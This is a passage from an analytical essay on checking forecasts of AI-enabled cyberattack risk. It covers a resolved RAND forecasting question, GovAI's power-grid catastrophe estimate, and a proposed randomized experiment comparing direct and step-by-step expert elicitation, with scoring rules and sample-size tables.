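At least one direct forecast about AI and cyberattacks already has a known outcome. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered critical infrastructure in the G20 countries. The question opened on December 19, 2025, and 67 people made 327 forecasts. The crowd's final forecast was 4% for "Yes", and the question resolved as "No" on July 1, 2026.

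The Brier score is a common way to score such a forecast. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The crowd's 4% forecast scored 0.0016 (0.04²), while a 20% forecast would have scored 0.04 (0.2²). But an event with a true probability of 20% fails to happen four times in five, so one "No" is only weak evidence that 4% was the better forecast. The 4% was also the crowd's last forecast before the deadline, when little time remained for an attack, so its December forecast would be a fairer test.

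The "No" result depends heavily on the definition of an attack. An attack counted only if it made substantial use of AI, disrupted operations, and came from a state-linked group according to a credible source. Two hours of lost service could be enough disruption, but spying alone didn't count. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% were linked to states. The "No" therefore doesn't show that states had stopped attacking infrastructure.

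Later events might have made the question harder to settle. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* describes intrusions into systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. American officials increasingly suspect that hackers linked to China carried out the intrusions using an AI tool called Artex, but US agencies haven't publicly confirmed this, and China denies it. With a deadline at the end of 2026, the organisers would have had to decide whether the attribution was good enough and whether the intrusions had disrupted anything.

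### Disasters with no precedent

Recorded losses can't be used to check an estimate for a disaster far larger than any so far. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines an attack that causes $100 billion in damage. Such an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week, which is about 10,000 times the disruption from any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

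Suppose one method puts the chance of such a blackout at 0.1% a year and the other at 1%. The expected damage is then $100 million a year by the first estimate and $1 billion by the second, a difference that could decide whether a developer releases a model. But ten years without a blackout would only slightly favour the lower estimate, because that outcome is 99% likely under the first estimate and 90% likely under the second. It would take about 250 years without a blackout to favour the lower estimate by ten to one.

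Researchers can at least test some parts of a step-by-step model, for example by measuring how often hackers with AI get into a copy of a control system. In this case, that would miss the main difficulty. The GovAI report finds no single technical bottleneck and argues that the real constraint is the ability to coordinate attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets. It suggests that attacks causing $10 billion in damage, which look considerably easier, may make a better threshold for safeguards. They may also be easier to learn about from smaller incidents, though GovAI had only two large attacks since 2009 to use when comparing its worm estimates with past losses.

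### An experiment to compare the methods

For more ordinary losses, an experiment could separate the two disagreements between Roger and SaferAI. The organisers would randomly assign experts to four groups. Two groups would estimate totals directly and two would answer step-by-step questions. In each pair, one group would see only an AI model's benchmark scores, and the other would see a full dossier with cyber-range results, transcripts and reports from early users. The organisers would withhold the model's name, although some experts might recognise the model anyway.

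All four groups would have to predict the same outcomes, such as next quarter's ransom payments, insurance claims for stolen data or breach reports to a regulator. The organisers would name the data source for each outcome in advance. They would also fix the formulas for the step-by-step groups before seeing any answers, since they could otherwise adjust a formula until its total looked reasonable. Everyone should get the same time and pay, or the experts with more questions might do better because they thought for longer.

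The organisers could measure accuracy by how many times too high or too low a group's central estimate is. For calibration, they would count how often the true value falls inside the experts' 90% ranges. An expert can get a perfect count with absurdly wide ranges, so the organisers also need a score that penalises width. For a range from L to U and a true value x outside it, one such score is

ln(U/L) + 20 × (the distance from ln x to the nearer end of the logarithmic range)

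Lower scores are better, and only the first term counts if x is inside the range. Suppose losses turn out to be $50 billion. An expert who said $20–40 billion scores 0.69 + 20 × 0.22, or about 5.2. An expert who said $10–100 billion scores 2.3, which is better despite the wider range.

The table gives three possible results, with each group's typical error as a factor (2 means half or double the true value).

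| Direct, scores only | Direct, dossier | Step-by-step, scores only | Step-by-step, dossier | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 | Roger is right that experts make better use of full information when they judge the total |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | SaferAI is right that narrow questions help, whatever the evidence |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | The evidence matters and the breadth of the question doesn't |

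The third result would fit fairly well with SaferAI's existing plan to use more kinds of evidence. If an average of the direct and step-by-step estimates were more accurate than either alone, that would support using the two together, as GovAI did. The organisers should also include a simple trend line as a fifth method in the comparison.

The number of outcomes needed depends on how different the methods are. Let δ be the average difference between the two methods' errors, measured in logarithms, and s the standard deviation of that difference from one outcome to the next. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the organisers need about

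n = 7.85 × (s/δ)²

independent outcomes. Nobody has measured s, so the table assumes 0.8. Outcomes from the same quarter aren't independent, because one wave of attacks can affect them all. If the differences have a correlation of 0.1 within a quarter, ten outcomes are worth only about five independent ones.

| Typical error of the worse method | Typical error of the better method | Independent outcomes needed | Quarters needed, with ten outcomes in each |
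|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 11 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 31 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 152 | 29 |

A large difference would show up within a year or two, but a small one would take over seven years, and by then the AI models in the study would be long out of date. Checking calibration takes similar numbers of outcomes. About 24 independent outcomes are needed to distinguish well-calibrated experts from those whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time, and about 86 if the ranges contain it 80% of the time.

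Recruiting may be harder than paying for the study. The organisers would need 80 experts, 20 in each group, and SaferAI had to approach 43 people to get nine. At SaferAI's cost of roughly $1,100 per expert for one scenario, a single round with 80 people would cost about $90,000. Each step-by-step expert would judge only one AI model and so make about ten estimates per outcome rather than SaferAI's 50, but ten outcomes would still require 100 estimates. The organisers could give each expert two or three outcomes instead of all ten.

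This experiment would still score only totals. To test estimates of uplift, the organisers could add a contest in which teams of hackers attack copies of the same network and a random half of the teams get the AI model. Beforehand, the direct groups would predict how many teams would complete the whole attack with and without AI, the step-by-step groups would predict the success rate at each step, and the organisers could check both predictions against the results. A few dozen teams would be enough only if AI raised the success rate a lot. The contest would show which method better predicts whether attacks succeed, but it would not test estimates of how many criminals would try or how much their victims would lose.
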